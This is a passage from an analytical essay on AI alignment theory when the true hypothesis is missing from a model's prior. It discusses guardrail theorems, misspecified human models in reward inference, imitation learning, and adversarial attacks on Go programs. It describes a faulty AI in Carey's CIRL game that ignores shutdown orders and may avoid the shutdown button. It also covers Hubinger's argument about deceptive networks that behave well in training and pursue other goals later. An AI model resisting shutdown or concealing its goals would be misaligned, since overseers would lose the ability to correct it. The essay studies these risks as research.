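|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes | Either | +$1.10 |
| Yes, no | The second | −$1.00 |
| No, yes | The first | −$1.00 |
| No, no | Either | −$1.00 |

Each row has a probability of 1/4, so Bob's expected result is 1/4 × 1.10 − 3/4 × 1 = −$0.475 per round. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* calls this a Dutch book, a series of bets that look fair but guarantee a loss. Bob's loss isn't strictly guaranteed, since he can win any single round, but over 100 rounds he loses $47.50 on average, and his chance of coming out ahead is negligible.

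Bob can escape by dropping the assumption that his bet doesn't influence the answer. He could then believe that whichever way he bets, the answer comes out the other way three times in four, and he would refuse to bet. This belief gets the causes wrong, because the bet doesn't change the answer to the question, which Omega chose with the bet in mind. But it gives Bob the right odds, which are all he needs here.

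He could even learn this without knowing anything about Omega. If he treated betting and refusing as two slot machines, he would soon find that betting loses almost 48 cents a turn and refusing loses nothing. His loss therefore comes from one false certainty, and a richer set of ordinary hypotheses can prevent it. The example doesn't show that every Bayesian must lose. But it is hard for a designer to know beforehand which harmless-looking assumption a clever opponent will exploit. An infra-Bayesian agent refuses the bet without adopting a false story about causes, because it doesn't commit to any one probability for which question Omega will ask.

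### A safety theorem that assumes the truth is in the prior

The same gap appears in other researchers' work on AI safety. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants to build a guardrail that estimates the probability that an AI's proposed action will cause harm and blocks the action if the probability is too high. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues ask whether such a guardrail could come with a mathematical guarantee.

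They compare the problem to consulting a committee of wise people, one of whom has the correct theory of the world, though nobody knows which. A majority vote could miss a danger that only the correct member sees. If the guardrail instead uses the highest probability of harm that any member gives, it can't underestimate the true probability. But a single alarmist can then block everything, so the method should ignore members whose theories fit the data badly.

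The main theorem makes this precise for data that can change over time and depend on the past. The method ranks theories by their probability given the data so far. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it, where α is a small number chosen by the designer. Suppose α is less than δ × P, where P is the prior probability of the true theory and δ is the risk of failure the designer will accept. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, at all times and for every action under consideration, the true probability of harm is no higher than the highest probability of harm given by any theory the method keeps.

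The proof uses the fact that, under Bayes' rule, the reciprocal of the true theory's probability never rises on average when the data come from that theory. So the chance that the true theory's probability ever falls below δ × P is at most δ. Unless that happens, the true theory stays on the list, and the highest estimate on the list is at least as high as the true theory's estimate.

For example, if the true theory has a prior probability of one in a thousand and the designer accepts a 1% risk of failure, α must be below one in 100,000. A smaller prior probability requires a smaller α, which makes the list longer and the guardrail more cautious. Under a Solomonoff-style prior, a true theory 1,000 bits long would have a prior probability of about 10⁻³⁰¹. α would have to be smaller still, and the list would then probably include some theory that predicts disaster from almost any action. The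 designer also has to choose α without knowing P, since nobody knows which theory is true. A grain of truth therefore makes the theorem valid but not necessarily useful.

An experiment by Bengio and colleagues shows this trade-off on a small scale. In each of 10,000 episodes, an agent had up to 25 turns to choose among ten slot machines, and a machine exploded if its payout exceeded a threshold. A hidden list of ten 0s and 1s determined the average payouts, and the agent began by assigning equal probability to all 1,024 possible lists. With α close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With α close to one, the guardrail rarely intervened and the agent often died. The correct list was always among the agent's hypotheses, so the experiment didn't test what happens when the truth is missing.

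If the true theory is missing, P is zero, so no positive α meets the theorem's condition and the guarantee no longer applies. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, a coin is fair, but the prior gives weight to only two theories, one that the coin lands heads with probability, say, 90%, and the other that it does so with probability 10%. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the first theory by nine, and each tail divides them by nine. Since the coin is fair, the difference between the numbers of heads and tails wanders up and down without limit. The learner therefore becomes almost certain of one theory, then of the other, and keeps switching forever.

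Now suppose that an action causes harm if the next flip lands heads, so the true probability of harm is 50%. Set α to one in a thousand. Whenever tails lead by four or more, the 90% theory drops off the list, and the guardrail estimates the probability of harm at 10%. In the long run, tails lead by that much about half the time. Making α a thousand times smaller hardly helps, since it only raises the necessary lead from four to seven. More data doesn't help either, because the lead tends to grow with more flips.

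Adding a fair coin to the hypotheses would solve this problem, but in the open world nobody knows what to add. For data that come independently from a fixed source, Bengio and colleagues suggest replacing the missing truth with the theories in the class that predict the data best on average. Given enough data, almost all the probability then goes to these theories. In the coin example, however, the two theories predict equally well on average, so both qualify and the learner keeps switching between them.

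Even a single closest theory wouldn't restore the bound on harm, because the guardrail would be cautious only relative to that theory's predictions, which might be wrong about harm. A theory can predict millions of ordinary events better than its rivals and still be badly wrong about one rare disaster, because the disaster contributes almost nothing to its average error.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge the assumption, and one of their open problems suggests a way to weaken it. People often judge danger from partial stories about what could go wrong, without a complete theory of the world. If bounds could be derived from only partial explanations, the prior might not need to give weight to a completely correct model. Diffractor and Vanessa want something similar from infra-Bayesianism, though they arrived at it from a different direction.

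### Scientist AI and the meaning of a correct answer

Bengio's wider plan is to build a "Scientist AI", a system that explains data and answers questions with probabilities but has no goals of its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a design in which one part proposes theories of the world and another combines their predictions by Bayes' rule, with a prior that favours short theories. The plan sets no limit on the length of a theory, to make the family of theories as expressive as possible.

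In principle, this gives some weight to any world that the chosen language can describe, but researchers have used the proposed training methods only on short theories in narrow domains. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* adopts the Bayesian approach but acknowledges that it "remains open" whether the approach is neutral enough about the choice of theories.

The plan includes a guarantee that more computing power will bring the system's answers closer to the correct probabilities, meaning those that follow from the prior and the data by Bayes' rule. If the prior leaves out the truth, even a system with unlimited computing power would converge on the wrong answer.

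The latest version of the argument, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), explicitly distinguishes the Bayesian answer from the true process that generates the data. The paper states that the Bayesian answer can be wrong because of "misspecification, insufficient data, or a bad prior". It calls a predictor honest if it approximates the Bayesian answer without regard to the effects of its predictions, so an honest predictor can be mistaken.

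Bengio and colleagues' theorem concerns a different danger, that training might accidentally produce a predictor with hidden goals. To cause serious harm despite a guardrail, such a predictor would have to underestimate the harm in a coordinated way across many questions. They argue that very few of the predictors that training could produce do this. Their training method also never rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers, so it doesn't steer training towards those few. Given these and other assumptions, they prove that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor.

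This theorem guarantees less than the 2024 bound, so it doesn't need the true theory to be in the prior. It uses the Bayesian answer to measure danger as well, so a predictor counts as safe if the prior and the data make the harm it would cause unlikely. If every theory with significant weight misses the same hazard, an honest predictor will miss it too, and so will the guardrail, which relies on that predictor. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that they don't rule this out.

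The result is a partial counterexample to the necessity thesis, because it shows that a theory of alignment can give useful results about hidden goals without assuming realizability. But a guarantee about how much harm an AI will do in the actual world still requires some reason to believe that the hypotheses include the relevant dangers.

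## Humans who do not fit the agent's model of them

An AI that serves people needs hypotheses about them as well as about the rest of the world. Nobody can write down everything that people value, so many proposals have the AI learn people's values from their behaviour, which is called *inverse reinforcement learning*. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which assigns a number to each outcome, and the agent looks for behaviour that earns a high total. In the inverse problem, the agent observes the behaviour and has to infer the reward function.

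To do this, the agent needs a *behavioural model*, which gives the probability of each choice for any reward function a person might have. Each hypothesis therefore has two parts: what the person wants, and how those wants lead to choices. A common behavioural model is *Boltzmann rationality*, in which people choose an option with probability proportional to e^(β × reward). At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they choose the best option more reliably.

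Designers usually let the AI consider many reward functions but only one model of how people choose. If people choose in some other way, the hypothesis class doesn't contain the truth, even if it includes their exact reward function.

### An option the person never saw

Suppose a shopper's rewards for products A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0. An AI considers two hypotheses, the true one and one in which the rewards are 1, 2 and 0, and starts with even odds between them. The AI correctly assumes that the shopper chooses with probability proportional to e^reward. But A is on a high shelf, so the shopper sees only B and C, while the AI assumes the shopper is choosing among all three.

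| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's prediction from the true rewards | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9% |
| AI's prediction from the rival rewards | 24.5% | 66.5% | 9% |
| What the shopper does | 0% | 73% | 27% |

Each time the shopper chooses B, the odds in favour of the rival hypothesis go up by a factor of e (about 2.7). Choosing C leaves the odds unchanged, because both hypotheses give it the same probability. In 20 choices the shopper typically picks B 14 or 15 times, which brings the odds to about two million to one in favour of this false hypothesis. If the AI then does the shopping, it buys B every time, though the shopper would prefer A.

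An AI that knew what the shopper could see would learn more slowly, but it would come to favour the truth. Each choice of B would favour the rival by a factor of only 1.2, and each choice of C would favour the truth by a factor of 2.3. After 20 typical choices the odds would be about five to one for the truth, and after 200 about 15 million to one. More data makes the mistaken AI more confident in the wrong answer.

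Even under the rival hypothesis, the shopper should pick A about a quarter of the time, and the probability of 20 choices without a single A is only about 0.4%. This is a warning that all the hypotheses may be wrong, but Bayes' rule can't detect that because it only compares them with one another. A designer could add a separate test for data that fit none of the hypotheses. The test could stop the AI from acting on its conclusion, but it wouldn't show whether A was hidden, sold out or unpopular.

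*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) studies this kind of error systematically. In the paper's example, a shop sells two packs of peanuts, and the shopper notices only the expensive one with flashy packaging. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packs concludes that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

In simulations, a robot had to learn a person's preferences about crossing a grid containing lava. The simulated person demonstrated the best route from a limited set, but the robot assumed the person was choosing from a different set. The true reward function was always among the robot's hypotheses, so any harm came from this wrong assumption. The harm is measured as regret, which is how much less reward the robot earned than one that knew the right set.

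| Robot's assumed set, compared with the person's | Was the best route open to the person? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller | Yes | 0.04 |
| Larger | Yes | −0.04 |
| Partly overlapping | Yes | −0.001 |
| Larger | No | 0.228 |
| Partly overlapping | No | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so the mistake often made no difference to what the robot did. The high average in the last row comes from a few disasters, the worst with a regret of almost 25. In one such case, the person had only bad routes to choose from and picked the one with slightly less lava. The robot assumed the person could have chosen other routes, all of them shorter and with less lava, so it inferred that the person wanted long routes through lava.

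The first two rows cancel out because, if the person would choose the same route from either set, swapping the sets turns a harmful error into an equally helpful one. When both versions are equally likely, the mean regret is exactly zero.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that the AI err towards assuming a large set, which makes the disastrous last row less likely. This is sensible but doesn't remove the problem. The shopper who never saw A belongs in the fourth row, where the AI's assumed set is larger than the real one and the person's set lacks the best option. Freedman and colleagues also picked most of their choice sets at random, and real people's blind spots are more systematic. In a separate test, the simulated person assumed that every route had to end at the goal, so they overlooked the route that avoided the lava. This plausible mistake alone caused a regret of 0.666.

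### Small errors in the model of choice

People depart from simple behavioural models in many other ways, such as misjudging risks and giving extra weight to rewards that come soon. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that a full account of how preferences lead to behaviour would answer many of the main questions in cognitive science and psychology. They expect every usable model to be somewhat wrong, except perhaps in very narrow domains. The important question is then whether a slightly wrong model makes the inferred values slightly wrong or very wrong.

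In an earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) asked which errors in a model of human behavior still let a learner with unlimited data find a reward function with the same best policies as the true one. The Boltzmann model is fairly tolerant. It gives the right result for anyone who takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often, whatever the exact probabilities. This doesn't cover the shopper, who never picks A. A model that assumes people always act optimally tolerates no error.

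Neither model is robust to a wrong discount factor, the number that sets how much value a reward loses for each turn of delay. Skalse and Abate expected this to matter less than it sounds, because they had required *exactly* the same best policies and supposed that a nearly correct discount factor would give a nearly correct result.

A loan shows how that can fail. Suppose someone can borrow 900 coins today and must repay 1,000 tomorrow. If they value tomorrow's coins at 0.89 of today's, the loan is worth 900 − 890 = 10 coins to them, so they take it. An AI that assumes a factor of 0.91 calculates that the loan is worth 900 − 910 = −10 coins to anyone who likes coins, and so expects such a person to refuse. If its other hypothesis is that the person wants to get rid of coins, which predicts taking the loan, an error of 0.02 leads the AI to adopt the opposite of the truth. A smaller error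 can do the same, since some loan's terms will always fall between the two discount factors.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measured the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0, where both rank all policies in the same order, to 1, where they rank them in opposite orders. They proved that if the agent is wrong about the human's discount factor, however slightly, the inferred reward function cannot be guaranteed to be closer than 0.5 to the true one, and at that distance the two are nearly unrelated. This holds for all the standard behavioural models, in any environment where actions affect what happens next. Small errors about how the environment responds to actions have the same effect.

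These are worst cases. An AI that saw the borrower take a loan of 950 coins against a repayment of 1,000 would correctly conclude that the borrower likes coins, since the loan is attractive at either discount factor. The distance measure also ignores how strongly a person cares. It treats someone who barely prefers tea to coffee as the opposite of someone who barely prefers coffee to tea, even though they behave almost identically and confusing them does little harm. The theorems do rule out a guarantee covering every reward function a person might have, and an alignment theory is supposed to provide a guarantee.

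Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic, though they also prove a worst-case theorem. For any data from a task with a continuous range of actions, they can construct a hypothetical person who differs arbitrarily little from the AI's model, but whose rewards the AI gets badly wrong. This person is slightly more likely than the model predicts to take exactly the actions that appear in the data. Hong and colleagues argue that a bias towards exactly those actions is unlikely in practice.

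Hong and colleagues' main theorem adds an assumption called strong log-concavity, which roughly means that the evidence from any choice has a single clear peak as the reward function varies. The expected squared error in the inferred reward is then at most 2/c times the gap between the person's real behaviour and the model's predictions, where c measures how sharp the peak is. The theorem covers wrong discount factors without contradicting Skalse and Abate, because the assumption excludes many of the reward functions that cause the problem they describe. Skalse and Abate object that the assumption is hard to interpret and that Hong and colleagues don't establish when it holds. Hong and colleagues themselves give a simple navigation problem where it fails.

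The researchers also tested the idea with ten volunteers who played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The volunteers misjudged gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate them, then had an AI infer the position of the landing pad from the imitator's flights, using behavioural models that ranged from a near-perfect pilot to an exact copy of the imitator. The closer the model was to the human behaviour, the smaller the error. This is encouraging, but a person's values are much harder to describe than the goal of this game. The AI only had to find one number, and the researchers had already specified that the players wanted to land on a pad.

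Training language models on human feedback to fit people's preferences involves the same kind of inference. A rater compares two answers, and the training method treats the rater's choice as noisy evidence of which is better. As Freedman and colleagues note, the choice set is just the pair shown, so the hidden-option problem doesn't arise in the same form. The rest of the behavioural model can still be wrong. If raters can't check the facts and tend to pick the more confident answer, a method that treats their choices as judgements of quality will reward confidence.

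### A sign error and a shutdown button

Wrong assumptions about people can also remove an AI's reason to accept correction. In an *assistance game*, the AI tries to maximise a person's reward function, which only the person knows. Supporters argued that the AI would let the person switch it off, because an instruction to shut down is evidence that its plan is bad.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, tested this argument with small games (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the original name for assistance games). In one game, the person's reward function depends on a number θ, which only the person knows and which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A risky plan earns 2 − 52θ, so it earns 2 if θ is 0 and loses 50 if θ is 1. A safe plan earns 1. There is also a 10% chance that a programmer made a sign error that causes the AI to believe the risky plan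 earns 2 + 52θ.

The faulty AI is still uncertain about θ, as the theory requires. But it expects the risky plan to earn either 2 or 54, so nothing the person tells it about θ can change its decision. It carries on even if the person orders it to shut down. This loses 50 in the 5% of cases where θ is 1 and the AI is faulty, which lowers the average result by 2.5. Nothing in the game earns more than 2, so on average the person would do better to leave the AI switched off.

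The theorems behind the argument assume that the AI has the correct posterior over θ, which a faulty AI does not have. Carey concludes that an AI would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter before we could rely on those theorems instead of a working shutdown button. Carey also concludes that reasoning over every possible world and every possible set of values is intractable.

Carey would rather rely on a weaker assumption, such as that one small, carefully checked module works. If such a module forces the AI to obey shutdown orders in this game, the person can earn 0.9 on average. This is a real alternative to making the AI's whole hypothesis class correct. But the benefit disappears if the AI can avoid situations in which the person can press the button, and an AI that expects to earn 54 has a strong incentive to do so. He tried compensating the AI for being shut down,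 and found that this worked or failed depending on whether avoiding the button slightly reduced or slightly increased the AI's reward.

### Values that behaviour does not settle

In all these cases, the AI went wrong because the truth was missing from its hypotheses, but learning values from behaviour can also fail when the truth is among them.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes a mild version of this problem. Suppose a person with one goal always chooses action X because only X is optimal, while a person with a second goal is equally happy with X or Y and chooses X half the time. An AI that starts with even odds on the two goals and sees X once can give the first goal a probability of only 2/3, even if the person is perfectly rational and the AI knows it. Here, at least, seeing the same choice again would help.

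*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that even if an AI knew exactly what a person would do in every situation, that knowledge alone would not determine what the person wants. The AI would still have to explain the behaviour as the product of a reward function and a *planner*, the process that turns the person's rewards into actions, including any biases. A chess player who keeps losing might want to win and play badly, or want to lose and play well. Every reward function fits every possible behaviour, because there is always a planner that ignores the rewards and produces that behaviour anyway.

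Armstrong and Mindermann show that the usual rule of preferring the simplest explanation can't settle which of several equally good fits to a person's behaviour is right, because some absurd explanations are about as simple as any can be. One is that the person wants nothing and just behaves this way. Another is that the person is perfectly rational and wants, at each moment, to do exactly what they do. A third is that the person wants to avoid everything they do and always picks the worst available action. Each consists of a description of the behaviour plus a few lines of code. Any other explanation must also contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, so it can't be much shorter.

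A sensible explanation, with recognisable desires and biases, is probably longer. It has to specify, for example, how strongly irrelevant numbers influence what a person will pay, and why the effect is stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that sensible explanations are longer but don't prove it. They do prove that any sensible explanation has an almost equally simple opposite, in which the person's values are reversed and the planner tries to minimise them. An AI that chose the opposite explanation would predict the person perfectly but work against everything they want.

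Suppose the AI's prior contains a grain of truth, meaning that it gives a positive probability to the person's real reward function and real planner together. By the merging-of-opinions theorem, the AI's predictions of the person's behaviour then converge to the truth. But the rival explanations predict the same behaviour, so correct predictions can't show which one is right. This counts against any version of the root thesis that includes learning human values, since at least part of the difficulty remains when the problem is realizable.

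Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an AI needs "normative assumptions" about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People seem to share such assumptions, since they often agree about one another's motives and mistakes.

Kosoy rejects their conclusion that inferring goals from behaviour alone is essentially impossible. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* she accepts that any behaviour is optimal for a utility function that rewards exactly that behaviour, and that this defeats naive attempts to infer goals from actions. But one aim of her agenda is a theory for recognising which systems are agents, and what kind of agents they are, without knowing their goals in advance. She regards Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's measure of intelligence as a partial step. It scores a policy by its average success across computable environments, but it depends on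 choosing a utility function and a programming language in advance.

The two positions may be closer than they seem. A theory that treated people as fairly competent agents with fairly simple goals would reject all three of the absurd explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann could reply that this premise about people is the kind of normative assumption they meant. On either view, enlarging the hypothesis class doesn't supply that premise.

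### Imitating a person instead

An AI could avoid this ambiguity by imitating a trusted person without working out what the person wants. Explanations that differ about values but predict the same actions would then work equally well for imitation. The AI still needs a hypothesis class, which now consists of policies the person might be following.

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an imitator that asks for help when it is unsure. It gives every policy in its class some prior probability and updates by Bayes' rule when it sees the demonstrator act. At each turn it lists the most probable policies, using the same rule and parameter α that Bengio and colleagues later used for their guardrail. It then takes each action with the lowest probability that any listed policy gives that action. These probabilities usually add up to less than one, and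 with the remaining probability the imitator asks the demonstrator to act. Suppose the list has two policies, one that chooses X 60% of the time and Y 40%, and another that chooses each half the time. The imitator then chooses X with probability 50% and Y with probability 40%, and asks 10% of the time.

Let w be the prior probability of the demonstrator's true policy. With probability at least 1 − α/w, that policy stays on the list forever. If it does, the imitator's action probabilities converge to the demonstrator's. The imitator also asks less and less often. If one cubes its probability of asking at each turn and adds up the results over all time, the expected total is at most

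|A| × α⁻³ × (24/w + 12),

where |A| is the number of possible actions. Because the total is finite, the probability of asking must shrink towards zero.

Earlier theory covered only environments that restart, such as a driving simulator that replaces the car after a crash. This theory doesn't need restarts. Its last theorem shows that an event that would be extremely unlikely with the demonstrator in charge stays unlikely with the imitator in charge, provided the true policy stays on the list. The theorem applies however bad the event is, so in principle it covers catastrophes.

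In a small test, the demonstrator was a travel agent who picked restaurants for three fussy clients. For each client, she included each of four features, such as vegetarian options or a Michelin star, with a fixed probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1. This gave the imitator 531,441 policies to consider. In a typical run, the clients made about 12,000 requests and the imitator asked for help with about 490 of them. No client ever left because of bad recommendations.

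The guarantees are far weaker than these results. If all the policies in the test start with equal weight, the formula above gives a limit of about 2 × 10⁵⁰, which even an imitator that asked for help at every turn would satisfy. The theorem about unlikely events is similarly loose. In a problem with only two actions, where the true policy has a prior probability of one half and α is 0.01, the theorem gives a useful bound for even a single turn only if the demonstrator's own probability of causing the event is below roughly 10⁻²⁰⁰. Cohen and colleagues call the way their bounds depend on w a weakness, and they don't know whether better bounds are possible. Their main achievement is to show that a guarantee of this kind is possible.

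The theorems also assume that the demonstrator's true policy is in the hypothesis class. Cohen and colleagues allow very large classes, such as all policies that a program can compute in time proportional to the length of the history. But they say the assumption is often infeasible, because a computational model of a person will always differ from the person. They find it plausible that an imitator whose class contains a good approximation of the demonstrator's policy would also avoid disasters, but they don't prove it.

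The restaurant test shows what can happen without the assumption. Suppose one client wants vegetarian options half the time, so the travel agent includes them with probability 1/2, which the imitator doesn't consider possible. Each "yes" from the agent doubles the odds of 2/3 against 1/3, and each "no" halves them. In the test α was 10⁻¹⁴, so the imitator discards one of the two probabilities once "yes" or "no" is ahead by 47, which takes about 2,200 answers on average. If it has settled everything else about this client by then, it stops asking about the client and gets no more data that could correct it. The harm here is slight, but the imitator goes on recommending vegetarian restaurants either a third or two thirds of the time, as confident as it would be if it were right. The learner in Bengio and colleagues' coin example at least kept changing its estimate.

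There is a partial remedy, because some guarantees for imitation don't need realizability. Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification*, consider learners that can't copy the expert exactly, such as a self-driving car that can't read a person's hand gestures or a humanoid robot whose body differs from a human's. They prove an agnostic guarantee for a learner that chooses from a finite set of policies. Its loss compared with the expert is at most

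3/(1 − γ) × (distance from the expert to the nearest available policy),

plus a term that shrinks as the number of demonstrations grows. Here γ is the discount factor, and the distance compares how often the two policies reach each situation and take each action in it. If the reward per turn is between 0 and 1, the largest possible total is 1/(1 − γ). A distance of 0.01 therefore costs at most 3% of that total, however long the task.

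According to the necessity thesis, alignment needs results of this kind, and this one comes from fairly ordinary learning theory. But the learner must already know how the environment responds to every policy it might choose, and few agents in the open world could. The guarantee also concerns average reward, with a fixed limit on how much any one turn can matter. A policy can therefore score very close to the expert's and still differ from it in a rare situation where a mistake is catastrophic, the case that Cohen and colleagues most wanted to cover.

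### Kosoy and Hubinger on the weak point

Kosoy and Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who studies how training could produce deceptive AI, have debated where Bayesian schemes of this kind are most likely to fail. One possible reason for failure is that the theorems describe an agent that weighs all its hypotheses by Bayes' rule, whereas deep learning searches for a single neural network that performs well in training.

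Hubinger argued that this search could favour a deceptive network. He compared two networks that plan equally well, one with the goal its designers intended and one with some arbitrary goal. The second could behave well during training in order to pursue its own goal later, so both would look the same to the designers. The deceptive network could have almost any simple goal, but the aligned one would have to contain a full description of what the designers want. If training favours simpler networks, it would tend to find the deceptive one.

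Kosoy agreed that this explains how an AI could go wrong in situations unlike those in training. But in the scheme she was defending, the designers train the AI on environments drawn at random from its prior. If the problem is realizable, the real world can be treated as another draw from that prior, so a deceptive network can't tell when training has ended. Hubinger replied that any AI capable enough to be competitive would probably be able to tell. Kosoy answered that this intuition assumes that realizability is false, so he should regard realizability, rather than the difference between Bayesian methods and deep learning, as the main weakness.

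At first Hubinger didn't see the connection. He took realizability to mean only that the truth has a non-zero prior probability, which wouldn't stop a deceptive network from having a higher one. Kosoy explained that she meant something more useful, because in a Bayesian setting the guarantees get stronger as the prior probability of the true environment rises. Hubinger then agreed that realizability, as she defined it, was the difficulty, and said he seriously doubted that such an assumption could hold in practice. Kosoy doubts that too, so they agreed about the weak point of the theory. Hubinger didn't concede that deep learning would behave like the Bayesian ideal if the assumption were true.

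His first objection still has some force, as a short calculation shows. Suppose an AI misbehaves with probability ε in an environment drawn at random from the prior, and the real environment has prior probability w. Its probability of misbehaving in the real environment is then at most ε/w. If ε is one in a million and w is one in a thousand, the bound is one in a thousand, which is reassuring. But w can be far smaller, like the 10⁻³⁰¹ of the 1,000-bit theory in the guardrail example. A deceptive network could then behave perfectly in every environment that training is likely to produce and still misbehave in the real one, even though the problem is realizable.

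## Objection: deep learning copes with misspecification in practice

Hubinger's point that deep learning searches for one network instead of weighing hypotheses by Bayes' rule leads to a broader objection. No neural network contains an exact description of the universe, so every AI model in use already works in a non-realizable setting. By late 2026 such models were proving open theorems and finishing software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. If the lack of a true hypothesis were a serious obstacle, they should fail far more often than they do.

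Some of this success is in alignment research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents worked on ten known faults of AI models, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained a model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and tried to raise its scores on public safety tests without making it less capable. The best methods also worked on a test the agents hadn't trained for, in audits that used longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Methods from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each, did less well. Starting the agents from the researchers' ideas didn't improve the results.

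Nobody had a theorem saying that these methods would work.

### Why training needs no true hypothesis

Training adjusts a network's parameters to lower its average error on examples, and it can find a good predictor even if no available predictor is exactly right. For simple cases, learning theory provides an agnostic guarantee, meaning one that doesn't assume any candidate is exactly right. Suppose a learner picks, from a million candidate predictors, the one that makes the fewest errors on 100,000 examples, all drawn independently from one source. With 99% probability, its error rate on new examples from that source is within two percentage points of the best candidate's. Modern networks have far too many possible settings for this particular calculation to explain their success, but training them also only requires finding a good predictor.

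Engineers can also retrain a model when something unexpected happens. In the casino example, a player who stopped checking after ten trials stayed with the rigged machine and earned only 10 coins. A second player, who checks again after every 50 further turns and leaves if the machine has paid nothing in those turns, would leave after turn 60 and earn 480 coins on average. Neither player has a hypothesis about rigged machines. AI companies do something similar when they find a new kind of failure, collect examples of it and train the next model on them.

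The second player recovers because the mistake is visible and loses little money. If the machine could take all the player's money on turn 11, looking back on turn 60 would be useless. Chen and colleagues worked under similarly favourable conditions. They chose faults that public tests already measure, so an objective score showed whether a fix had worked. They contrast this with tasks that are hard to supervise, where people might not notice an AI's errors.

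*Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute, points out that even constant retraining on fresh data during use gives only an average-case regret bound, so single errors can still occur. A system that makes ten million decisions a day, with one harmful error per million, makes about ten harmful errors a day. That may be acceptable in a shopping assistant, but not where one error could cause a disaster.

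### Napoleon and the ideal agent

David Matolcsi, who devised the examples of the dominated action and the Morse code messages, raises a stronger objection, which applies to the whole project of proving theorems about ideal agents. He reached it after studying infra-Bayesianism for three months under Kosoy's mentorship.

He begins with the case for that project. Nobody can read the neural network of AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go, and work out how it will respond to scholar's mate, a quick checkmate that catches beginners. But AlphaZero's play approximates minimax, which follows every line of play to the end and assumes the best reply at each step. Minimax would take far too long to run for chess, but it is simple enough that we can prove it won't fall for scholar's mate, and then hope that AlphaZero is close enough to minimax not to fall for it either. We might learn about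 powerful AIs in the same way, from theorems about an ideal general agent.

Matolcsi doubts that the first dangerous AIs will be close enough to the ideal. He imagines that the first AIs able to defeat humanity will be about as capable as Napoleon and Edward Teller (a physicist who helped develop the hydrogen bomb) combined, with an immense capacity to copy themselves. Napoleon pursued some goals fairly consistently and sometimes changed his mind when he saw new evidence, so in a weak sense he approximated a Bayesian agent. But a better mathematical understanding of how Bayesian and infra-Bayesian agents differ would hardly have helped British generals predict his movements, or his schoolteacher raise him as a peaceful citizen. Matolcsi expects the first transformative AI to be a collection of heuristics, as Napoleon was, but much stranger.

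He considers two ways to rescue the theory. The first is for developers to build powerful AI on principles they understand, but he expects poorly understood training methods to produce it first. In late 2026, such methods still produce the leading systems. The second is for mathematicians to explain deep learning well enough to show how it approximates an ideal agent. He would welcome a theory of deep learning, but he suspects it would describe something very different from the ideal, as a successful theory of the human brain probably would.

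The comparison with Napoleon has a weakness. His teacher couldn't choose how his brain learned, copy him or replay his childhood with different lessons. AI developers can do the equivalent of all three, so a theorem about a *training procedure* could help them even if the resulting system is messy. The guarantee for a million predictors is such a theorem, and it holds whether the chosen predictor is an elegant formula or a collection of special cases. Matolcsi's argument counts most against theorems whose conclusions apply only to an agent that reasons ideally.

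### A superhuman Go program with a blind spot

Go can test both objections because programs play it far better than people and an ideal player is easy to define. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest Go program available to the public. They chose it because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. KataGo's network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search looks ahead from the most promising moves. KataGo learns by playing against itself, and mathematicians have proved that idealised versions of self-play converge to a strategy no opponent can exploit.

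The researchers trained an opponent, called an adversary, against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could only place stones or pass, like any player, but it could consult KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Training the first adversary took 0.13% as much computing power as training KataGo. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo's network playing without search. It did so by tricking KataGo into passing, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go.

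The researchers then barred KataGo from passing too early, which left it about as strong as before, and repeated the attack. This time the adversary found an unrelated weakness. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured it. Human experts learned the trick and used it to beat several superhuman programs. The adversary itself wins only by exploiting KataGo, and it loses to amateurs.

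KataGo's developers responded as a proponent of this objection would recommend, by adding ring positions to the program's training. These positions eventually appeared in a few tenths of a percent of its practice games, and later versions defended well against the original adversary. But Wang and colleagues trained that adversary further, and it won nearly half its games against a version from May 2023. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested versions with more than twice as much defensive training, and a new adversary beat those too. A human expert could also reproduce these attacks. The table gives results for the ring attack. Its last two rows involve newer adversaries as well as newer versions of KataGo.

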